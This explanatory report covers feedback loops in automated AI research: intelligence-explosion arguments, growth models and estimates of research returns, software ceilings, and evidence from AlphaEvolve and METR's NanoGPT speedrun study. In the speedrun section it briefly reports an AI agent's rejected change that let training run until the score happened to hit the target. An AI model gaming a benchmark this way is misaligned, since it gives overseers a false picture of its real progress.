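# Feedback loops in automated design and research, and the limits set by training time and communication

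## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use their AI systems to help design the next ones. Better systems may be better designers, so progress in AI may speed up further progress. This is a feedback loop, a process in which the output of each round becomes an input to the next. Some researchers expect the loop to make AI research, and later other sciences, advance far faster than people can manage. Others expect the easy gains to run out.

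One turn of the loop might begin when a developer asks a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text, to look for waste in the procedure that will train its successor. If the model finds a change that halves the computing needed, the developer can use the saved computing to train a larger successor or to train it for longer, which makes it more capable than it would otherwise have been. The developer then gives the successor the same task, and it looks for the next saving with more skill.

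Small versions of this have already happened. Ord (2026) lists several in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, including AI systems that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks (2016) and a more efficient way to multiply matrices (2022), an operation neural networks perform constantly. People still did almost all the rest of the work.

The full argument has five premises:

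1. AI systems can do the work of designing AI systems.
2. Better designers make better designs.
3. The gains from each round do not shrink faster than the designers improve.
4. Human research is slow partly because each researcher takes years to train, and partly because people share what they know slowly.
5. Automated researchers (AI systems that do a human researcher's work, from ideas to experiments) can largely avoid both limits.

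If all five hold, research could proceed faster than humans can do it until something else limits it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, lists the likely limits: computing power for experiments, data for training, tasks that may be hard to automate, and processes that take a long time.

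The argument needs a stronger version of Premise 2 than the truism it sounds like. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's version as the key issue: within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. The word "equal" matters because gains that shrink at each step can add up to a limited total. If a designer that is 10% better produces a successor only 1% better again, which produces one a further 0.1% better, and so on, better designers are still making better designs, but the whole endless series adds up to a gain of about 11%.

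The two premises about human limits are partly independent of whether the feedback loop keeps accelerating. Even if gains shrink too fast for that, a laboratory that can copy a trained researcher in minutes still gets a large increase in pace, though perhaps only once. And a loop with strong enough returns could accelerate even if automated researchers were no better than people at sharing what they know.

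### Models, weights and compute

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The weights hold whatever the model has learned. A training run is the computation that sets the weights, by feeding the network example after example and adjusting them slightly each time to improve its outputs. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run for the most advanced models can take three months or more.

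A training run produces a file of weights, which a developer can load onto many machines at once. Each machine runs its own copy of the model on its own task, and every copy starts with everything the model learned in training. The number of copies depends on the hardware available. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

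Compute means the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and test ideas about them. These three uses compete for chips, so a chip running an automated researcher is not available for that researcher's experiments.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency, *A*, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Halving the compute doubles *A*. One simple measure is the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. By their figures, that compute fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. They note that a fuller measure would also count what models can do beyond predicting text and allow for savings that depend on the model's scale.

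The argument is mostly about software because a better model can contribute to further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware first requires years of manufacturing and construction.

### Where the argument came from

The idea is decades older than any machine that could test it. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. By 1959 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, was describing the feedback loop itself.

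Later writers quote the version of the argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". People would never need to invent anything else. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* includes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which shorter versions of the passage leave out. It also quotes his forecast that such a machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which was wrong. His guess that the method would involve "vast artificial neural circuitry" has proved more accurate.

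The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Its origin is unclear, but Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, with popularising it in 2001 and 2008 and plausibly with coining it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a "seed AI", a single system designed to improve itself, and thought the most likely outcome was an extremely rapid rise to superintelligence. His 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* argued that a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or improve explosively when applied to itself, with very little chance of steady progress. By 2013 he was treating the size of the returns as an open problem, though he still defended the prediction of explosive improvement.

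Writers have since used the phrase in several senses. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology. Others reserve it for full automation. Ord applies it to everything from slight AI assistance to AI doing all of the work, including cases where the gains die out. "Feedback loop" is the safer term because it doesn't imply how the process ends.

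The premises about human limits come from a separate line of work that compared digital minds with biological ones. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists many advantages of digital minds, including uploads, which are hypothetical human minds moved into software. The first co-operative advantage it lists is copying. A child takes close to two or even three decades to become capable of productive work, depending on the work, while a digital mind can be copied very quickly for only the cost of the hardware to run it. Gains in speed also add up, since a mind that thinks 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year.

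Sotala then turns to communication. People misunderstand one another because they attach the same words to different concepts, and they can listen and read only so fast. Copies of one mind would share their concepts, and digital minds in general could send far more information at once. They might also share skills directly, so that one mind could master a skill and pass it to all the others. Sotala credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) with the extreme case, in which a whole population hands nearly all of its skills to a few shared modules.

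Sotala concedes that several of these advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. He was writing before large language models, and some of the advantages apply to them more than others. Copying a whole model is trivial, but moving one skill from one model to another is much harder.

### Shapes of growth

Progress can be very fast without accelerating in the sense that matters here. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency or any other measure of how good the designers are. Growth is linear if *A* gains the same amount every year, and exponential if it gains in proportion to its current size, like money at compound interest. Growth is faster than exponential if the yearly percentage gain keeps rising. Ord distinguishes two kinds of faster-than-exponential growth that are easy to confuse.

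In the illustrative figures below, every curve starts at 2 and reaches 4 after one year.

| Growth | *A* gains in proportion to | Start | 1 year | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | nothing (fixed amount) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.8 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Exponential | *A* | 2 | 4 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Double exponential | *A* × log *A* | 2 | 4 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
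| Hyperbolic | *A* × *A* | 2 | 4 | 8 | 40 | infinite | – | – |

In the exponential row, *A* grows by 100% every year. In the double exponential row, it grows by 100%, then 300%, then 1,500%, then 25,500%, but it is still finite at every date. In the hyperbolic row, *A* reaches infinity after two years, which is called singular growth. Models of AI progress commonly make the rate of improvement depend on some power of *A*, and in such models any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord argues that this comes from the choice of formula. The double exponential row shows that growth can be faster than exponential without being singular.

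Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Exponential growth in nature is usually the early part of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, and hyperbolic growth could be the early part of a similar curve. Even if growth were hyperbolic only briefly, it could span an enormous range of capability. Each cycle of the loop also takes time, and singular growth requires this generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

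### From a loop to an explosion

Much of the disagreement about this subject comes from confusing four things that Cunningham and colleagues define separately: a feedback loop, full automation of research, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion.

Feedback loops are common and mostly undramatic. For decades, better computer chips have run better chip-design software. A loop can also stop after a single turn. *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into efficient machine instructions. Running the compiler on its own code makes it faster once, but a second pass gains nothing. The improvement does not compound, just as the interest on a bond does not compound if it is never reinvested.

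Cunningham and colleagues define full automation as the point at which AI systems can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might keep employing people after that point, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. Full automation in this sense does not imply any particular rate of progress.

Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. AI has advanced quickly in recent years, but developers were also buying much more compute, so the quick advances alone do not show that the loop sustains itself. Using a rough calibration from 2026, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening. A loop that became strong enough could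 later weaken and stop sustaining acceleration.

"Intelligence explosion" has no agreed meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic acceleration that achieves years of advances in months or less. Double exponential growth could easily meet the looser definition but never the strict one, so two people who give very different odds of an "intelligence explosion" may expect similar futures. The looser definition is more useful, and "singular growth" can be reserved for growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

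Full automation need not lead to an explosion, though Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. Yudkowsky describes a scenario he calls the intelligence fizzle, in which engineers build AI at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann and could run millions of copies. Because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries, the millions accomplish only slightly more than one would. There is no explosion, even though the machines can do everything a great researcher can. He also describes a scenario milder than an explosion, which he calls combustion. In it, AI labour gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, perhaps until output doubles every few months. That would transform the world but still leave people some chance to react.

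The same feedback loop can be below or above the threshold. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he warns that he is not arguing by analogy. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and whether the reaction keeps growing depends on how many new neutrons each one leads to on average. While Enrico Fermi's team kept that average below one, the neutron count rose a little and levelled off each time they withdrew the control rod further. When the average reached 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down.

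Progress can accelerate without full automation. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the number of human researchers can stay fixed while AI systems raise the productivity of the whole enterprise, and progress accelerates if the combined feedback is strong enough. But as other work speeds up, the researchers may become a bottleneck that no other input can replace, weakening the feedback loop.

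## Diminishing returns and how a loop runs out of easy gains

The third premise, that the gains do not shrink too fast, depends on two opposing effects. Research gets harder as researchers use up the easiest discoveries, but a loop that runs on AI labour also adds researchers, because more efficient AI systems let the same chips run more copies. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

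Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy example to illustrate how progress can speed up or slow down. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI.) One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and its first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

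If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. Efficiency would become infinite after eight months if this pattern continued forever. The tipping point is reached when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

### The standard model

Most economic models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research by people:

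Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is the rate at which it improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is.

The exponent λ captures the stepping-on-toes effect, the loss from duplication and coordination when many researchers work at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 52% if λ is 0.6. A later section covers the evidence on the size of λ.

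The exponent β measures the fishing-out effect, or how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers and a β of 0.5, this rate falls by about 29% every time A doubles. A field can keep its growth steady only by adding researchers, and the ratio r = λ/β is the number of doublings of A it gets for each doubling of the workforce. For example, doubling the number of researchers produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency if r is 1.2, but only half a doubling if r is 0.5.

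Automation changes what determines L. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is the compute that runs them multiplied by how efficiently they use it, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute C fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, the rate rises as A rises. If r is below 1, the rate falls as A rises, and if r is exactly 1, the rate is constant and A grows exponentially.

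Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but they give different values away from it. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 in this report and 1.5 in Ord's usage.

Putting A in the formula for labour also limits the model to AI systems that become cheaper to run, and therefore more numerous, but not more intelligent. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that would bring larger gains.

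Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. The table shows how r affects the timing if the first doubling takes 12 months, with β fixed at 0.5 and λ varying.

| λ | r | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) | Infinite point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 12.9 months | 24 months | 167 months | never |
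| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months | never |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 11.2 months | 6 months | 90 months | 179 months |
| 1 | 2 | 8.5 months | 11 days | 40 months | 41 months |

In the first row, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before. In the third row, each takes 7% less time, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of 179 months. In the last row, the total is about 41 months, and the first ten doublings take up nearly all of it, so most of the progress comes at the end.

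The rows on either side of the threshold look similar at first. Three doublings take 39 months when r is 0.8 and 34 months when r is 1.2, and measurements of AI progress are far too noisy to detect that difference reliably. Ord adds that if the true relationship between A and its rate of improvement does not follow the formula, good returns over a limited period are only weak evidence about what happens later.

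Nor does falling below the threshold guarantee slow progress. Forethought works out a case where r is 0.7 and full automation has already brought the first doubling down to a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. With r at 3, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five. (These two cases leave out the stepping-on-toes effect.)

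### Estimates of r

The model provides a way to measure r before anyone has automated research. If growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues derive this ratio and put it at about 1 for AI, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They count both people and compute for experiments as inputs, but they don't know how companies divide their spending between the two.

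The best-known evidence that research productivity is falling comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared growth with research effort across the US economy and in fields such as agriculture and semiconductors. They found that steady growth needed ever more research. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gives the Bloom team's estimate of r for the whole economy as about 0.32. Epoch AI repeated the analysis and got 0.25. At 0.32, research effort has to grow almost ninefold for technology to double.

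The feedback loop would die out quickly if returns to AI research diminished as fast as they do on average across the economy, but that average is a poor guide to any single field. Computer hardware is at the other extreme. Davidson estimates that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for the graphics chips used in AI, although Forethought warns that both figures may be too high.

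Software is more relevant to the argument. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in a 2024 paper that Epoch AI summarises. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and estimate how much it adds to the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The researchers converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests. Their estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is below the threshold of 1 but close enough that the data do not rule out a value above it.

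For four other fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years and the number of authors who published relevant work, so they started with a broad range of possible values and updated it on a single data point for each field.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Efficiency measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | computing time for a given playing strength |
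| Linear programming | 1.1 | efficiency of programs that solve optimisation problems |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | compute needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | amount of experience needed for training |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | efficiency of programs that solve logic problems |

The four weaker estimates are all above 1, but none significantly. For computer vision, the middle 90% of the distribution runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI puts more weight on chess because the data are better, though chess programs are very different from frontier AI models. It concludes that the evidence is consistent with self-sustaining acceleration in software progress but does not strongly support it.

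Another weakness of the vision and reinforcement-learning figures is that they measure training efficiency. In the formula L = CA, A must measure how efficiently a finished system runs, since that determines how many copies fit on the available chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, suggests that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a twofold to fourfold gain in running efficiency.

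In the original Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson start mainly from the vision estimate of 1.4. They also make a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The median rate of improvement on large problems was 28% a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which would put r at about 4. They rightly take this figure with "an especially large grain of salt", because job and degree counts are a crude measure of research on algorithms.

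They then raise their overall estimate, because the vision data leave out much of what makes software better. Developers also improve models after the main training, and these gains multiply the gains from training. They also give some weight to new capabilities, and arrive at a range of about 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where researchers could no longer count on more compute for experiments every year. The final range extends well above and below the threshold, and its position depends more on the adjustments than on the data.

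Davidson and Houlden also start from 1.4. They double the estimate to allow for capabilities, then raise it to about 4 for improvements after training. They cut it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, then to 1.7 to account for the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware has opened up in the past. OpenAI's researchers found that the efficiency of image recognition at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months, compared with Epoch's nine months for a measure that let the scale change. Finally, Davidson and Houlden cut the estimate to 1.2 to allow for the progress software will make before full automation.

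The range around the central estimate of 1.2 is 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that r is above 1. The steps mostly multiply one another, so halving any factor would lower the central estimate to 0.6. Dropping the upward adjustment for capabilities would be enough to do this. Even if 1.2 is right, acceleration would start gradually. At the central values, which also allow for the part of research that depends on experiments rather than thinking, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

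Hardware scale may have a larger effect than either Forethought paper allows for. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for the main phase of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold a year at small scales. Some apparent software progress may therefore be useful only if compute keeps growing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which a model's capability equals its training compute T multiplied by either A or T, whichever is smaller. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and further gains in A add nothing. They also offer a more hopeful reading, in which developers looked mainly for methods that worked at large scale because they were buying more compute every year. An automated workforce with fixed hardware would have reason to look for other methods, and might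 find efficiency gains that people passed over.

### How easy gains end

In Jones's equation, growth slows when r is below 1, but A still rises without limit. In the first row of the table above, it eventually grows as the tenth power of time. Real software cannot improve without limit, since no algorithm will ever run an expert-level researcher on a pocket calculator. At some point r has to fall, and progress then slows or stops even if the loop began above the threshold.

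Engineers can calculate the limit of some gains in advance. For example, if a kernel (low-level code that carries out one operation on a chip) already runs at 50% of maximum efficiency, it can become at most twice as fast. An automated researcher may find that improvement in an afternoon, but the kernel cannot get any faster after that.

Other gains lose their value because something else has not improved. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI systems are good at improving only the second. Making it ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5. Because the first process still uses 50 units, overall efficiency can never more than double, however much the second improves.

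Cunningham and colleagues use the term growth spurt for a loop that meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while, then drops below it as the unimproved process comes to take up most of the resources. They expect the largest boosts where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones where checking takes many, such as designing a new architecture (the basic structure of the network). A burst of progress on easily checked work would therefore be weak evidence that AI research as a whole is about to accelerate. The spurt would continue only if AI systems also became useful on the work that limits overall progress.

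Beyond these local limits, Ord lists several ceilings that could stop the process as a whole:

- Even a perfect neural network may fall far short of the best intelligence that some other kind of algorithm could get from the same compute.
- Even the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The available training data may lack information that a system needs, especially knowledge that people don't put into words or that depends on context.
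- Intelligence itself has limits. A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn new facts, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.

The process could also stall below all of these because of some weakness in the AI system that started it. So an intelligence explosion could end with a system that is far from perfect, and two explosions could end at quite different levels.

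Someone who tracks only a system's growth rate may see little sign of a ceiling until it is close. In the simplest model of an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling K that the system's level A has reached, so that Ȧ = kA(1 − A/K). When A is a tenth of K, it still grows at 90% of its original rate. Three more doublings take it to 80% of K, where the rate has dropped to 20% of the original.

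### How far away the limits are

In Forethought's follow-up paper, Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how much more efficient AI training could become before it matched human learning. They suppose that developers use about 10^28 operations to train the first AI systems that can take over all AI research, while a human learns over a lifetime with about 10^24. On those figures, the gap is a factor of 10,000. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they put it between 100 and 1,000,000.

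They then ask how far human learning is from the best possible. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one piece per second. A common rule for language models is to train on about 20 pieces of data for every adjustable number in the network, and by that standard a human lifetime provides far too little data. They estimate that fixing this could make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. They also include smaller factors for better teaching material, for the time experts spend on things unrelated to their work, and for biological constraints that do not apply to computers. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of between 10^4 and 10^14, and they lower the upper end to 10^10 in case they have counted some gains twice.

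Together, the two parts leave room for software to improve by six to 16 factors of ten. The authors acknowledge that this is mostly guesswork. The rule for language models may not apply to brains, and multiplying many uncertain factors produces a very large number even if each is only slightly too generous. The 700-fold improvement in the compute needed to match GPT-2 is a little under three factors of ten, so even the bottom of the range is about twice as many factors of ten as the progress measured so far. In 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last for more than one factor of ten.

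Still, the limits are unlikely to lie just above the human level. Eth and Davidson point out that humans are probably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, and there is no particular reason to think evolution stopped at the best design.

Davidson and Houlden feed these estimates into a simulation. They assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, which is a little under two factors of ten if the ceiling is 11 factors of ten away. Progress accelerates until then and slows afterwards, with most of the possible improvement still to come. They chose a straight-line decline for convenience, and returns could instead collapse much sooner or hold up until the limit was near.

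The simulation holds compute constant and compares the result with recent AI progress, half of which the authors attribute to software and half to compute. It gives these probabilities:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These results depend less on r than they appear to. The simulation begins with a jump in the pace of software progress when AI systems take over the research. The assumed jump ranges from twofold to 32-fold, with a median of eightfold. Making three years of overall progress in one year requires software to advance at six times its recent rate, because software has supplied only half of recent progress. Under the assumed distribution, the first jump has about a 60% chance of exceeding sixfold and about a 17% chance of exceeding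 20-fold, which would deliver ten years of overall progress in one. Both probabilities are close to those from the full simulation.

So the forecast of three years of progress in one rests mainly on the effect of a sudden increase in research labour, and it could come true even if the loop never accelerated afterwards. The size of the initial speed-up depends heavily on how much research can proceed without more compute, which a later section examines. Davidson and Houlden ask readers not to put much faith in the specific numbers. They conclude more broadly that progress could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without some fundamentally new approach to AI.

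### Linear progress and the choice of scale

The AI researcher François Chollet raised a more general objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Science already improves itself, since each generation of scientists uses the discoveries and instruments of the last. He argued that science advances only linearly, even though it takes in exponentially more people and money. If self-improving systems behave that way, an AI that improves itself should not cause an intelligence explosion.

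The first half of this fits the evidence from Bloom and colleagues well, because research effort has had to grow to keep progress steady. The second half depends on what "linearly" means. Suppose research effort doubles every ten years and technology doubles every 30. Technology then advances in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, and r is a third. If technology doubled every eight years instead, the line would still be straight, but r would be 1.25. Jones's model predicts exponential inputs and straight-line outputs for human research at any value of r, so one has to compare the two growth rates to learn what would happen in a closed loop.

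Chollet's objection would be stronger if technology improved by the same absolute amount each year while effort grew exponentially. Each doubling of effort would then produce a smaller percentage improvement than the last, r would fall towards zero, and the loop would certainly fizzle out. His objection therefore depends on a scale on which absolute amounts are meaningful, and most kinds of progress have no agreed scale of this kind.

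Whether progress in computer chess looks linear or exponential depends on the measure. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. An extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly by its rating but exponentially by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Researchers sometimes cite chess as a field where AI has improved only linearly because the Elo ratings of the best programs have risen along a roughly straight line.

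If a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, its logarithm does too, so a researcher can plot either one without changing a prediction of singular growth. The choice does matter for growth that is merely faster than exponential, because the logarithm can grow much more slowly.

Other changes of scale can create an infinity where nothing remarkable has happened. Engineers often measure reliability by how long a system runs between failures. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails once in 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in 1,000. A system that gets everything right has an infinite time between failures, but its success rate has only risen to 100%. Ord warns that the length of task an AI system can complete, a popular measure of AI progress, behaves somewhat like this. That length could become infinite on a fixed set of tasks while the system still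 lacked important abilities that the tasks did not test.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency are easier to relate to the next round of the feedback loop than gains in ratings or test scores, because doubling running efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that a given set of chips can support. Measured this way, Chollet's conclusion would follow if AI research resembled the US economy as a whole, with an r of about 0.3. But the estimates for software are much higher and lie on both sides of 1, so his general argument about science cannot establish whether his conclusion holds for AI research.

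The difficulty returns when AI systems become more capable as well as cheaper to run, because researchers must then decide how many extra copies a given gain in ability is worth. Davidson and Houlden compare two kinds of evidence. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling effective training compute is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They use 2, which gives a central estimate of 1.2 for r. The lower figure would reduce that estimate to almost exactly 1, and the higher one would raise it to 1.5.

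## How far AI already improves AI

High returns to research would matter little unless AI systems could do the design work (Premise 1) and more capable systems did it better (Premise 2). Some evidence now supports both premises. Developers already use improvements that AI systems found, and several groups have compared successive models with human experts on the same problems.

### Improvements already in use

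The clearest industrial example is AlphaEvolve, which Google built around its Gemini language models. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. The models propose changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the models use the scores to propose the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) says the system is particularly useful in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where progress is easy to measure.

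According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule tasks in Google's data centres, which frees an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made one kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time. Algorithmic efficiency has been improving roughly threefold a year, so a 1% saving equals about three days of progress at that rate.

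AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for designing the next generation of Google's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report published in May. Engineers built one of its circuit designs into the silicon, although it looked counterintuitive to them. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small store of quickly accessible data), a job that had taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

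Such gains can take many attempts. In a smaller experiment in March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent, an AI system that works on long tasks by itself, to improve the training of a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20 (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*). Together, the changes it kept cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them novel research, and many only adjusted existing settings.

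### The NanoGPT speedrun

Companies tend to publish their successes and rarely say how much human work an equal gain would have taken. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, therefore studied the NanoGPT speedrun, which has a public record of human effort. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. They all use the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 chips, but may change the model's structure, the training method or the low-level code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

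An earlier study by METR (2026) graded the first 77 records by how non-obvious their ideas were. The top grade went to contributions such as Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Muon cut the record by 21%, and developers later used it in far larger models. Many other records borrowed well-known techniques. Of the few records that contestants credited to AI systems, one gained about 1.2% by replacing slow loops with faster library code, and another gained about 0.9% by combining two operations on the chip.

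METR then estimated how much human work a 1% gain takes. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model that examined the code and discussion behind each record estimated about 10 hours per 1%, but its estimates were too low for the six records the contributors had reported on. After correcting for this, METR settled on 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

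The true total could be much higher than METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for everyone's work on all the records. The estimate leaves out the further hours that one contributor spent on general thinking and discussion, which he put at about 500 over the year.

The effort needed for a 1% gain stayed roughly constant while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. If that is right, the fishing-out effect β was close to zero over this range, and the contestants were running out of ideas much more slowly than usual. But the evidence consists of a few people's memories and a language model's guesses, and METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

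METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to beat record 78, a training time of about 86 seconds. The budget covered both the models' own running costs and the computing for their experiments. METR re-ran the results many times because training times vary and a lucky run can look like an improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4%.

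The agents compare better on smaller budgets. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would make equal progress. Beyond that point, people are the better buy. The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
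| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

These figures include every gain that survived re-testing, even some that the contest would reject. The maintainer would accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The best change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips, which it found by checking how long each training step took. One rejected change let training continue until the score happened to reach the target. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for other models than typical human contributions.

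### Gains within reach

Cunningham and Shetty had already proposed an explanation for why an agent can beat a person on a small budget and lose on a large one. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person picks slowly but can reach every apple, while a robot picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches. If x is the amount spent on people and y the amount spent on robots, then

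share of apples left = h e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h) e^(−ax)

Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and a and b are the rates at which people and robots find apples. The first term represents the low apples, which both can pick, and the second represents the high ones, which only people can pick.

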